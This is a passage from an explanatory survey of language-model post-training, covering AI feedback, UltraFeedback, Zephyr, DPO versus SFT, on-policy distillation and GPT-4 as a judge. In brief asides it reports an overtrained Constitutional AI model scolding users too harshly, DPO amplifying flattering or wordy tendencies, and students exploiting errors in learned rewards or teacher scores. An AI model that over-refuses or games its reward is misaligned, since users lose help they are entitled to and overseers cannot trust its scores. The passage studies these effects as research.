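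The SFT loss may explain why the student learned style first. Nearly every ChatGPT answer is fluent, organized and confident, so nearly every training example teaches that style, while a particular fact may appear once in the data or never. Gudibande and colleagues add that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, on roughly a thousand times more text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. If the teacher's answers contain facts the student hasn't learned, copying them may train the student to guess.

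The crowd workers missed much of this because they weren't experts and had little time to check facts. Their ratings did reflect a real improvement, since the imitation models had become better at following instructions. But the workers could also prefer a less accurate answer because it had a confident tone and a tidy list.

### Where AI feedback came from

All of this work was copying, but Gudibande and colleagues noted that a closed model might also supply feedback, which they hadn't tried. The method already existed, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had named it "RL from AI Feedback" in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a chatbot to decline harmful requests and explain its objections, without having people label thousands of harmful answers.

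The student wrote two answers to a provocative prompt. Another model then answered a multiple-choice question about which answer better fitted a written principle, such as being less harmful. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. They trained a reward model on 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

The judge was usually a model without chat training from the same series as the student. The new information came from the principles rather than from a stronger teacher. Even so, crowd workers found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. When the researchers trained it for too long, it scolded people too harshly or added stock reassurance to its replies, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

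### GPT-4 as the judge in UltraFeedback

The *UltraFeedback* dataset (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) brought AI feedback to open chatbots on a large scale, this time with a much stronger judge.

1. They collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets.
2. For each instruction, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4 itself, and had each write an answer.
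3. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving a reason for every score.
4. Averaging an answer's four scores gave an overall rating, from which they could form preference pairs.

The pool included models of different sizes from the same family, so similar writing styles appeared at different levels of quality. If one style had always come from the best model, a reward model could have learned to reward the style and ignore the content.

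Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on these ratings. Trained on GPT-4's ratings alone, it picked the answer people preferred in 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four datasets with human labels. Adding human preference data to the training data raised this to 71.0%.

They then used the reward model to choose among answers from an existing chatbot, UltraLM-13B, without changing the chatbot. They measured its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. With one answer per instruction, UltraLM won 76.5% of the comparisons. When the reward model picked one of two answers, UltraLM won 84.6%, and with 16 to choose from, it won 91.5%. UltraLM could already write better answers than it usually did, and the reward model could often pick them out.

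Reinforcement learning made some of this improvement permanent. Cui and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for the loop of writing, scoring and adjusting. It raised the student's average win rate on three chat tests from 52.9% to 69.7%, but its average score on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning rose only from 63.3 to 64.3. As with copying ChatGPT, the feedback changed the student's way of answering much more than its knowledge.

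GPT-4 was also the judge in those chat tests, so the researchers compared its verdicts with people's. It agreed with an individual annotator about 60% of the time. Annotators agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time, and chance agreement would be 33%. On the same 266 pairs, the student's average win rate was 64.3% according to people and 67.3% according to GPT-4. The gaps were larger on individual tests. On one of the three, GPT-4 gave the student 61% wins and people gave it 46%, while on another GPT-4 gave it 57% and people gave it 68%. Each test had fewer than about 100 pairs, so part of these gaps could be chance, but it's still risky to infer from the similar averages that GPT-4 and people have the same preferences.

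### Zephyr's three steps

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used this dataset to train a chatbot. They worked at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and started from Mistral 7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters. For a few months, their chatbot was the standard example of what AI feedback could do for a small model.

They first fine-tuned the student on UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5. Trained on the full set, the student learned faulty capitalization and would say it had no personal experiences before answering a question about cleaning a car. The team corrected the capitalization, filtered out the unwanted phrases and kept about 200,000 conversations.

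Next, they turned UltraFeedback's scores into pairs. For each prompt, the preferred answer was the one GPT-4 had scored highest, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other three. Finally, they trained the student on these pairs with DPO, using β = 0.1 and three passes through the data. A training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs, and no person labelled any of the data.

Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions that GPT-4 grades. Llama 2 Chat, which is ten times larger and was trained with human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and GPT-4 scored 8.99. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr won 90.6% of its comparisons and Llama 2 Chat won 92.7%. Zephyr remained much weaker than the closed models in math and coding.

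To find out which steps mattered, the team trained versions with some of them missing. These versions went through the preference data only once:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's preferred answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

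DPO failed without SFT because the model never properly learned the format of a conversation. After answering, it kept printing the markers that open a new turn. Tunstall and colleagues describe the full recipe as a large improvement on both tests. That is fair for MT-Bench, but on AlpacaEval one pass of DPO added only 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 on each score. The third and fourth rows use the same preferred answers. Training the student to copy them made it worse, but training it to prefer them to other answers made it better.

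In one sample problem, a startup spends $8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second, and the model has to find the total. The SFT version answered $16,000, while the DPO version worked through both years and reached $12,000. The team chose this example because it showed the difference well, so it is weak evidence of how often DPO corrects a sum. They also acknowledged that GPT-4 both supplied the training preferences and graded the results, and that it is known to favor long answers and models trained on its own output.

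### Was it the feedback, or just a better teacher?

Zephyr's demonstrations came from GPT-3.5 and its preferences from GPT-4. Its improvement in the last step could therefore be due to something preferences teach that demonstrations can't, or simply to GPT-4 being a better model than GPT-3.5. Sharma and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two explanations.

They used about 46,000 single-question prompts from ShareGPT and several base models, including Llama 7B, Mistral 7B and larger models from the Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. In the feedback condition, the student first learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, which was enough because SFT on the rest added little. For the other 90%, the researchers paired an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the student, had GPT-4 or Claude choose between them, and trained the student on these choices with DPO. They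 also tried the more usual method of pairing two of the student's own answers, but it produced weaker models.

The comparison condition was plain SFT on answers to all the prompts. The evaluation used AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and the same judge as in training, with the same written instructions for judging. This should have helped the feedback condition, since its students had trained on that judge's preferences.

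Training on the judge's feedback beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers by more than 10 percentage points, except for Llama 7B with GPT-4 as judge, which gained much less. But SFT on answers written by the judge matched or beat training on its feedback for every base model, whether the judge was GPT-4 or Claude. Each judge may have favored students that wrote like it, which would inflate the scores of students trained on its answers.

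They then used GPT-4's demonstrations in the feedback condition too, training the student on GPT-4's answers to 10% of the prompts and its preferences on the rest. This student did little or no better than one trained on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. So most of the earlier gain seems to have come from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, not from using preferences.

Because DPO's pairs are fixed, the researchers also tried PPO. They started from Mistral 7B after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. PPO added at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO and about 20 for SFT on GPT-4's answers. The PPO result is weak evidence because the researchers had little computing power for it and trained only a small set of added parameters.

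### One hundred actions

Sharma and colleagues illustrated one reason why copying the teacher could beat training on the same preferences that decide the test. In their example, a learner has only 100 possible actions, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's choices center on about the 80th percentile, and the weak student's center on about the 40th.

One learner copied 500,000 of the teacher's choices. For the other, the researchers drew 500,000 pairs of the student's own choices, labelled each pair by the true ranking and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the labels. They then calculated the best policy exactly, using the formula from the derivation of DPO. It makes an action's new probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the action's fitted score and β was set to 0.1. The copying learner earned a higher average reward, even though the judge labelled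 every pair correctly.

Some invented numbers show what went wrong. Suppose the student's choices follow a bell curve around action 40 with a standard deviation of 8, and the reward rises by 0.01 with each rank. Action 80 is then five standard deviations away, so the student is about 270,000 times less likely to choose it than action 40. The reward gap between the two actions is 0.4. Feedback therefore multiplies the odds of action 80 against action 40 by

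e^(0.4/0.1) = e⁴ ≈ 55

That still leaves action 80 about 4,900 times less likely than action 40. The student's average choice moves from 40 to about 46, while the teacher's stays around 80.

A smaller β would increase the effect of the learned reward. With β = 0.02, the factor becomes e²⁰, about 485 million, enough to make action 80 more likely than action 40. But the student would choose action 80 only about once in five million tries, and 500,000 pairs contain only a million choices. The judge has probably never seen action 80, so its learned score is a guess. A policy with a small β relies heavily on such guesses, and Sharma and colleagues warn that it would exploit errors in the learned reward.

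A judge can thus reinforce a good answer only if it is among the answers being judged. UltraLM's results fit this, because its 16 attempts already included good answers. The chatbot experiments were a little less restrictive than the 100-action example, since the teacher supplied one answer in each pair. But when GPT-3.5 was the teacher, the judge chose mostly between GPT-3.5's answers and the student's, and could not show the student a GPT-4 answer.

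Poor exploration is probably only part of the explanation. The researchers also swapped the preference data of two students. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of its comparisons after training on pairs that contained its own answers, and 68.5% after training on pairs that contained Llama 7B's. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's. The base model affected the win rate far more than which student's answers were in the pairs. The swap was only partial, because GPT-3.5 wrote half the answers in both sets of pairs, but it suggests that some base models can't make much use of feedback.

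Sharma and colleagues found that AI feedback helped most when the base model was strong and the judge was better than the teacher that wrote the demonstrations. They still expect feedback to outperform SFT when the pairs include good enough answers and the labels are accurate. In the 100-action example, the student must sometimes pick an action above the 80th percentile. Feedback could then have an advantage because it can train the student to concentrate on the best choices, while SFT reproduces the teacher's whole range, including its poor choices.

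They also limit the finding to AI teachers. People often find a good answer easier to recognize than to write, so human preferences can add a lot to human demonstrations. Fatigue doesn't limit GPT-4's writing, even in long answers, so its demonstrations are already close to the answers it prefers.

### When preferences add to demonstrations

Later experiments support the idea that the quality of the copied answers limits what SFT can achieve. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) includes a test much like the third row of Zephyr's table. SFT on UltraFeedback's preferred answers gave Mistral 7B AlpacaEval win rates below 2%, both with and without a correction for length, while DPO on the same data gave 9% to 17%. These rates are much lower than Zephyr's, so the two sets aren't comparable. A preferred answer in UltraFeedback is only the best of four from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4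 was one of the 17, so it answered only about 4 in every 17 prompts, and for the rest the student copied a weaker model. In Sharma and colleagues' setup, by contrast, GPT-4 answered every prompt.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained models using only UltraFeedback answers from weaker models. SFT on the preferred answers cut the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised it slightly, to 64.5. The model learned from the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair, even though it could already do better than both.

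They demonstrated the effect in a simpler experiment with bold section headings. A small Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. When the researchers reversed the preference, the number fell to 1.1. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the number stayed almost unchanged.

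This qualifies the lesson of the 100 actions. A language model can learn a direction from two answers and go further in that direction than either, because it doesn't treat its possible answers as separate items on a list. The best answer in the data therefore isn't a strict limit. But the model couldn't learn from the pairs how many headings were too many. If a judge's preferred answers tend to be longer or more flattering, DPO can exaggerate that tendency in the same way.

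Geng and colleagues even did without a judge. Tülu 3, an openly documented chatbot, had learned from pairs of answers that GPT-4o scored at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced those pairs with answers from a model of 3 billion parameters and one of 1.5 billion, always treating the larger model's answer as the better one. That was sometimes wrong, but the resulting chatbot matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 tests, so for this model, at least, a crude rule about size provided most of the value of the expensive labels.

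The best mix of demonstrations and preferences also depends on the amount of data. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of the two. With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, it was better to use mostly preferences. In summarization, helpfulness and school math, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

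A small proportion of demonstrations in the training data was still essential, especially for math. Base models often answered problems with a bare number or phrase. Because DPO penalizes large departures from the starting model, the models didn't learn to set out their reasoning in the required form from preferences alone. Using under 10% of the budget for demonstrations before preference training improved results on analytical tests by 15% to 20%.

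This seems to disagree with Sharma and colleagues, who found little use for preferences once the demonstrations were good. The difference may be partly because some demonstrations in *Balancing the Budget* were ordinary human writing, such as Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. That can't explain the math results, where GPT-4o supplied both kinds of data and the test checked the final answer instead of using a judge to compare replies. So good demonstrations don't always make preferences redundant, and the result may depend on the task and on how researchers measure success. Preferences were also cheaper in that study, at about 0.11 cents per label from GPT-4o, compared with about 0.23 cents per math demonstration.

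The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes the usual roles of SFT, which can introduce behavior the student rarely or never shows, and preference training, which mostly changes how likely the student is to show behavior it can already produce. It adds that any fixed set of preference pairs may fail to correct some errors if the pairs only rank other models' finished answers. These errors arise only after the student has started an answer in its own way, perhaps with a false first step that no other model would take.

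### What a closed model gives away

The developers of these chatbots never had access to GPT-4's internal workings. Gudibande and colleagues point out that a company selling access to a model can hide its training data, design and next-token probabilities. Without those probabilities, a developer can't use distillation in the older sense of matching the teacher's full set of probabilities, or read a 60/40 preference directly from the model as Lee and colleagues did. But customers still receive the model's text, which can be an answer to copy or a judgement of another answer. UltraFeedback consists largely of such judgements.

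Companies often forbid customers to use their models' output to train competing models. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at Toyota Research Institute, stated in an early version of their paper that the datasets were only for scientific evaluation and that the institute used no OpenAI or Anthropic data internally.

By 2026 the dispute had grown beyond research datasets. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the activity it described was collecting Claude's answers, particularly on coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic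 to that model within 24 hours.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also gave Claude grading tasks with a written scoring guide, which "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Anthropic didn't say how many of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were grading tasks. The total is much smaller than MiniMax's, but UltraFeedback had only about 64,000 instructions, so even part of DeepSeek's total could have made a useful set of judgements.

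These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and Anthropic also used them to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign to its developer with high confidence, using evidence such as network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. It also called distillation in general a "widely used and legitimate" method that large developers use on their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting in *Fortune*, placed the accusations in a long-running debate over where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins.

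Anthropic warned that models made this way were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. But the ChatGPT imitation study had found that its students became less toxic with more training, because they copied ChatGPT's refusals of certain requests. Both could be right, because whether safeguards carry over depends on which answers the developer collects. ShareGPT's users had asked about all kinds of things, so their conversations included refusals. A student trained only on a teacher's code and grading has few refusals to copy.

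## A teacher that scores each word of the student's own text

A student that learns only from a teacher's finished answers trains on text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. Suppose it drops a minus sign in the second line of a calculation. The teacher rarely makes that mistake, so its answers contain few examples of what comes after it or how to correct it. The student therefore has little training for this situation and is more likely to make another mistake.

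In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the student's current policy. The idea comes from research on programs that learned to steer karts and play video games.

### How mistakes compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad the problem can get. Suppose a learner departs from the expert's choice in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets. The task has T steps, and each step can cost at most 1. Then, on average,

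learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

The bound has one factor of T because every step is a chance to make the first mistake, and another because that mistake may spoil every later step. With ε = 0.001, the bound on the extra cost is 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200 steps.

That is an upper limit, but some tasks do show this kind of growth. Suppose a learner never recovers from its first mistake, so every remaining step is also wrong. With the same ε, it makes about 4.9 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, while a learner that recovered immediately would average 0.1 and 0.2.

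More demonstrations don't necessarily help. In one experiment, a person steered a kart around a track floating in space, and a program learned to copy the steering from the screen image. The program kept falling off no matter how many laps it trained on, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., a program that copied an expert got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so it never demonstrated how to get past one from close up.

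The remedy of Ross and colleagues is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation".

1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains to copy its actions.
2. The learner does the task, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached.
3. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developers keep the version that performs best in a separate test.

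Now let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. The bound becomes

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always repair the damage within about three steps, u is about 3. With ε = 0.001 again, the extra cost is then at most 0.3 over 100 steps and 0.6 over 200. But if a mistake is irreparable, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. In the kart experiment, the program stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds of one lap each.

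Lambert cautions that for language models this theory is more of an analogy, because their training compares probabilities rather than counting wrong actions. The quadratic bound may also be too pessimistic about copying. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyzes copying with the logarithmic loss that SFT uses. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the paper's bound on the difference between the learner's whole trajectories and the expert's doesn't grow with the length of the task. This assumes that the learner can copy the expert exactly, which a small student of a large model usually can't. The theory is therefore a reason to try on-policy training, but only experiments can show how much it helps a chatbot.

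### Scoring the student's tokens

In the language-model version, the student first answers a prompt. The teacher then processes the prompt and the answer together, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token, given everything the student had written up to that point. Each token gets the score

A = log π_T(token) − log π(token)

where π_T is the teacher's policy and π is the student's. If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher gives it 80%, the score is about +1.4. The teacher doesn't have to write anything, and it can score all the tokens in a single pass, which is much cheaper than writing an answer of the same length.

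Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, gives a real example in which the student answers a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because it was entirely predictable from the text before it. The scores therefore located the start of the mistake, which a single mark for the whole answer can't do. However, they measure how likely the teacher would be to continue in the same way, not whether the student is right.

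### Forward and reverse KL

Averaged over the tokens the student might write next, −A is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher. The divergence has two directions:

forward KL = sum over tokens w of π_T(w) · log( π_T(w) / π(w) )

reverse KL = sum over tokens w of π(w) · log( π(w) / π_T(w) )

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two models agree exactly. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. SFT on the teacher's text minimizes forward KL, because its average loss is the forward KL plus a constant that depends only on the teacher. On-policy distillation usually minimizes reverse KL.

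The choice matters when the student can't match the teacher. Suppose the sentence is "She drank a cup of …" and only three words are possible. The teacher gives "coffee" 50%, "tea" 49% and "gravel" 1%. Suppose also that the student is too limited to copy this and has to settle for one of two policies:

| Student's policy | Coffee | Tea | Gravel | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
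| Spread out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL favors the spread-out student because the concentrated one assigns "tea" a probability of only 0.01, while the teacher assigns it 0.49. That word alone adds 0.49 · log(0.49/0.01) ≈ 1.91 to the concentrated student's forward KL. Reverse KL favors the concentrated student because the spread-out one assigns "gravel" a probability of 0.333, while the teacher assigns it 0.01, which adds 0.333 · log(0.333/0.01) ≈ 1.17 to the spread-out student's reverse KL. Training with forward KL therefore pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might generate, even if the student also generates some things the teacher wouldn't. Training with reverse KL pushes it toward something the teacher assigns high probability, and it may drop good alternatives.

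Developers can choose the direction of the divergence separately from whether the teacher or the student writes the text. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) tested the combinations on math problems. Reverse KL gave higher scores after distillation but less varied answers, which left the student fewer alternatives to learn from in later reinforcement learning. In one comparison on student-written text, the student trained with reverse KL fell from about 45% to about 36% on a math test during reinforcement learning, while the one trained with forward KL rose from about 40% to about 45%.

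### From small translators to Qwen3

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) combined these ideas for language models under the name generalized knowledge distillation. The teacher was T5, an older Google language model, with about 3 billion parameters. The three students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million parameters, and had already learned each task by SFT. Training on the students' own text improved them 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods in summarizing news, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in school math.

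The method also needed less data. With 5% of the news articles and no human-written summaries, the smallest student did better than one trained by ordinary distillation on the full set with summaries. No direction of the divergence was best for every task. Forward KL worked well for school math, while reverse KL was much better for training a model to follow all kinds of instructions.

These were small models, mostly trained for one task at a time. The result that made the method popular came from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, put their largest models through four stages of training, including reinforcement learning, and then used two of them as teachers for the smaller ones. A small model first trained on the teachers' answers and then wrote its own, adjusting its probabilities towards a teacher's. For the 8-billion-parameter model,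 they compared this last step with reinforcement learning on math and programming problems:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' answers only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

AIME is a contest for American high-school students, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test. On-policy distillation gave better scores than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computing time. This comparison makes distillation look somewhat better than it is, because the teacher had already gone through its own compute-intensive reinforcement learning.

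Yang and colleagues also argue that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. With 64 attempts per problem, the share it solved at least once rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 contest and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 one, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. This is weak evidence, because each contest has 30 problems and each gain is therefore a single problem.

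Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, set out to replicate the result. It trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 prompts with answers from a larger reasoning model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. The company extrapolated that SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. That would have taken 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the teacher's answers already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. Both figures depend on the extrapolation. They also assume a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the experiment used the finished 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model because it worked slightly better.

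### How much each answer teaches

A preference label gives about one bit of information for a pair of answers, while on-policy distillation scores every token, which gives 1,000 scores if each answer has 500 tokens. Thinking Machines Lab compares on-policy distillation to a chess program that grades every move, and ordinary reinforcement learning to finding out only who won the game. The 1,000 scores aren't independent, so the student doesn't necessarily learn a thousand times as much.

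To measure the difference, the company trained a base model on math with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps. The copy reached the same level in fewer than 10 steps and used 50 to 100 times less computation, not counting what it took to train the teacher. Size and starting point can't explain the gap, because they were the same for teacher and student. The company's explanation is that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, whereas the student only has to learn the one already found.

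In another run, the copy trained on a single math problem, writing 5,120 answers to it, and came close to the teacher's score on AIME 2024. Models trained on one problem with reinforcement learning often memorize the answer. In this run, the many answers gave the teacher a variety of situations to score, and most of what the copy learned carried over to other problems.

### Specialist teachers in 2026

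Many models released in 2026 were distilled from teachers their own size, although distillation is usually pictured as a large model teaching a small one. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that a model trained in one skill by reinforcement learning tends to lose some of that skill while learning the next. Developers therefore train several copies of a model, each in one field such as math or programming, and use the copies as teachers for a single student.

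*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained one student with more than ten specialist teachers, which scored each word the student wrote. The math specialist scored its answers to math problems, and the programming specialist scored its code. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra use the same approach, and *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Kimi K3 as another example.

DeepSeek argues that this avoids the loss of ability that often results from averaging the specialists' parameters into one model. But *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned training on the specialists' own text did as well as the on-policy version, and merging parameters gave most of the benefit. The method's popularity among large developers therefore doesn't show that the student has to write the text.

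The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen3 model on a mix of chat data and its own internal documents. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then used the original model as the teacher on general chat prompts. This brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%. GLM-5's developers used an earlier version of their model in a similar way, to restore abilities that had weakened over several stages of training.

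### What the teacher has to provide

The developer needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, and the owner of a closed model can withhold them. The probabilities of the most likely tokens may be enough. In *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), the teachers supply probabilities for the top 32 tokens at each position. Teacher and student normally also have to divide text into the same tokens, or their probabilities can't be compared token by token. Lambert suggests that this requirement is partly why the method succeeds within a single developer's family of models.

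Developers disagree about how many probabilities they need. DeepSeek uses the whole vocabulary because it considers scores for single tokens too noisy and a cause of instability, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Zuo and colleagues found that scoring only the token the student had written worked about as well as comparing the 64 most likely tokens. They tested a student with 1.5 billion parameters and one teacher. Both could be right if noise is more harmful with DeepSeek's mix of ten specialists.

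### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

Li and colleagues also showed that a teacher's test scores are a poor guide to how well it teaches. Their student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. One teacher was a copy of this student after further reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The other teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. It scored slightly higher than the first teacher, but the student didn't improve at all when learning from it.

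They then made the improved copy the student. With the original 1.5-billion-parameter model as teacher, the student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. With the 7-billion-parameter model as teacher, it fell to about the same level, even though that teacher was slightly better at math than the student. The two teachers apparently assigned almost the same probabilities to the student's text. The larger model was better at what both had learned from DeepSeek-R1, but it seemingly had nothing new to teach the student.

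Yet given one correct and one incorrect answer by the original student, the larger model's scores favored the correct one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the teacher that succeeded. Li and colleagues suspect that the larger model's scores pull the student in conflicting directions that partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

A student can also be too different from its teacher to learn much. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) derives how far one update moves the probability p of a token that the student has written. For a given score, the change is proportional to p(1 − p)², within a factor of two. A token with a probability of 0.1% therefore moves about 150 times less than one at 33%, and the student seldom writes it. As in the problem of the 100 actions, the teacher can't reward a word that the student never writes.

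In one of their examples, the teacher gave the marker the student used to end its answers a probability about six billion times lower than the student did. Training taught the student to avoid that marker but not what the teacher would have written instead. The student's answers became long and repetitive, but its probabilities still closely matched the teacher's. They probably matched because any language model that has just processed the same sentence several times gives a high probability to another repetition.

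This example shows that the teacher can give bad text a high probability when such text would normally follow what the student has already written. Reverse KL can therefore be low even when the text is bad. Thinking Machines Lab had called the measure "unhackable" on the grounds that a low value always means behavior to which the teacher gives a high probability.

Long answers cause a similar problem. Li and colleagues took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Some decline is natural, because less of the answer is left to change. But training also worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, it broke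 down late in the run, and at 15,000 the breakdown began at the ends of the answers and spread towards the start. This is a concern for AI agents, whose tasks can run much longer.

The usual precaution is to begin with SFT on the teacher's answers, as the Qwen team did. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a base model trained on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation stayed ahead of one that skipped that step. So SFT and on-policy distillation seem to work better in sequence than as alternatives. Zhang and colleagues instead switched to forward KL wherever the student gave the teacher's favored tokens too little probability, which raised average math scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

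### Can the student pass its teacher?

Reverse KL is lowest when the student is identical to the teacher, so on-policy distillation has the same built-in limit as SFT. It can also make a better student worse, as it did with the improved 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it pulls the student toward the teacher's faults and hidden traits. Preference labels can let a student surpass its teacher because they record which of two answers the teacher would choose, whereas the teacher's probabilities only reflect how it would write.

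Adding another source of information to distillation can help a student surpass its teacher. Agarwal and colleagues combined distillation with a reward from a separate model that checked whether a news article supported its summary. By that model's scores, the student's summaries became more faithful than those of its teacher, which was 12 times larger. Because the student was trained to increase those same scores, they might overstate the improvement.

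A hint can serve the same purpose. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained its model Composer 2.5 partly on the model's own corrected behavior. A judge looks for common faults in the model's work and inserts a hint where it finds one. The model with the hint then acts as the teacher for the same model without it. The student can improve this way, but only on faults the judge can detect.

*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) compares the teacher with a reference model, such as the teacher before reinforcement learning, and trains the student to exaggerate the difference. For instance, if reinforcement learning doubled a token's probability from 20% to 40%, going twice as far on the logarithmic scale would make it 80%, before rescaling. This helps if the training moved the teacher in the right direction. But if it also made the teacher wordier or more flattering, the student would exaggerate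 that too, much as DPO turned a preference for three headings over two into 81 headings.

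## GPT-4 as a judge of other chatbots

Vicuna's developers used GPT-4's verdicts to claim that their chatbot had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Three months later, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), they tested how well such verdicts match people's by comparing GPT-4's choices with several thousand human votes. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 as a judge, but evaluators still use the study's grading formats and checks for bias.

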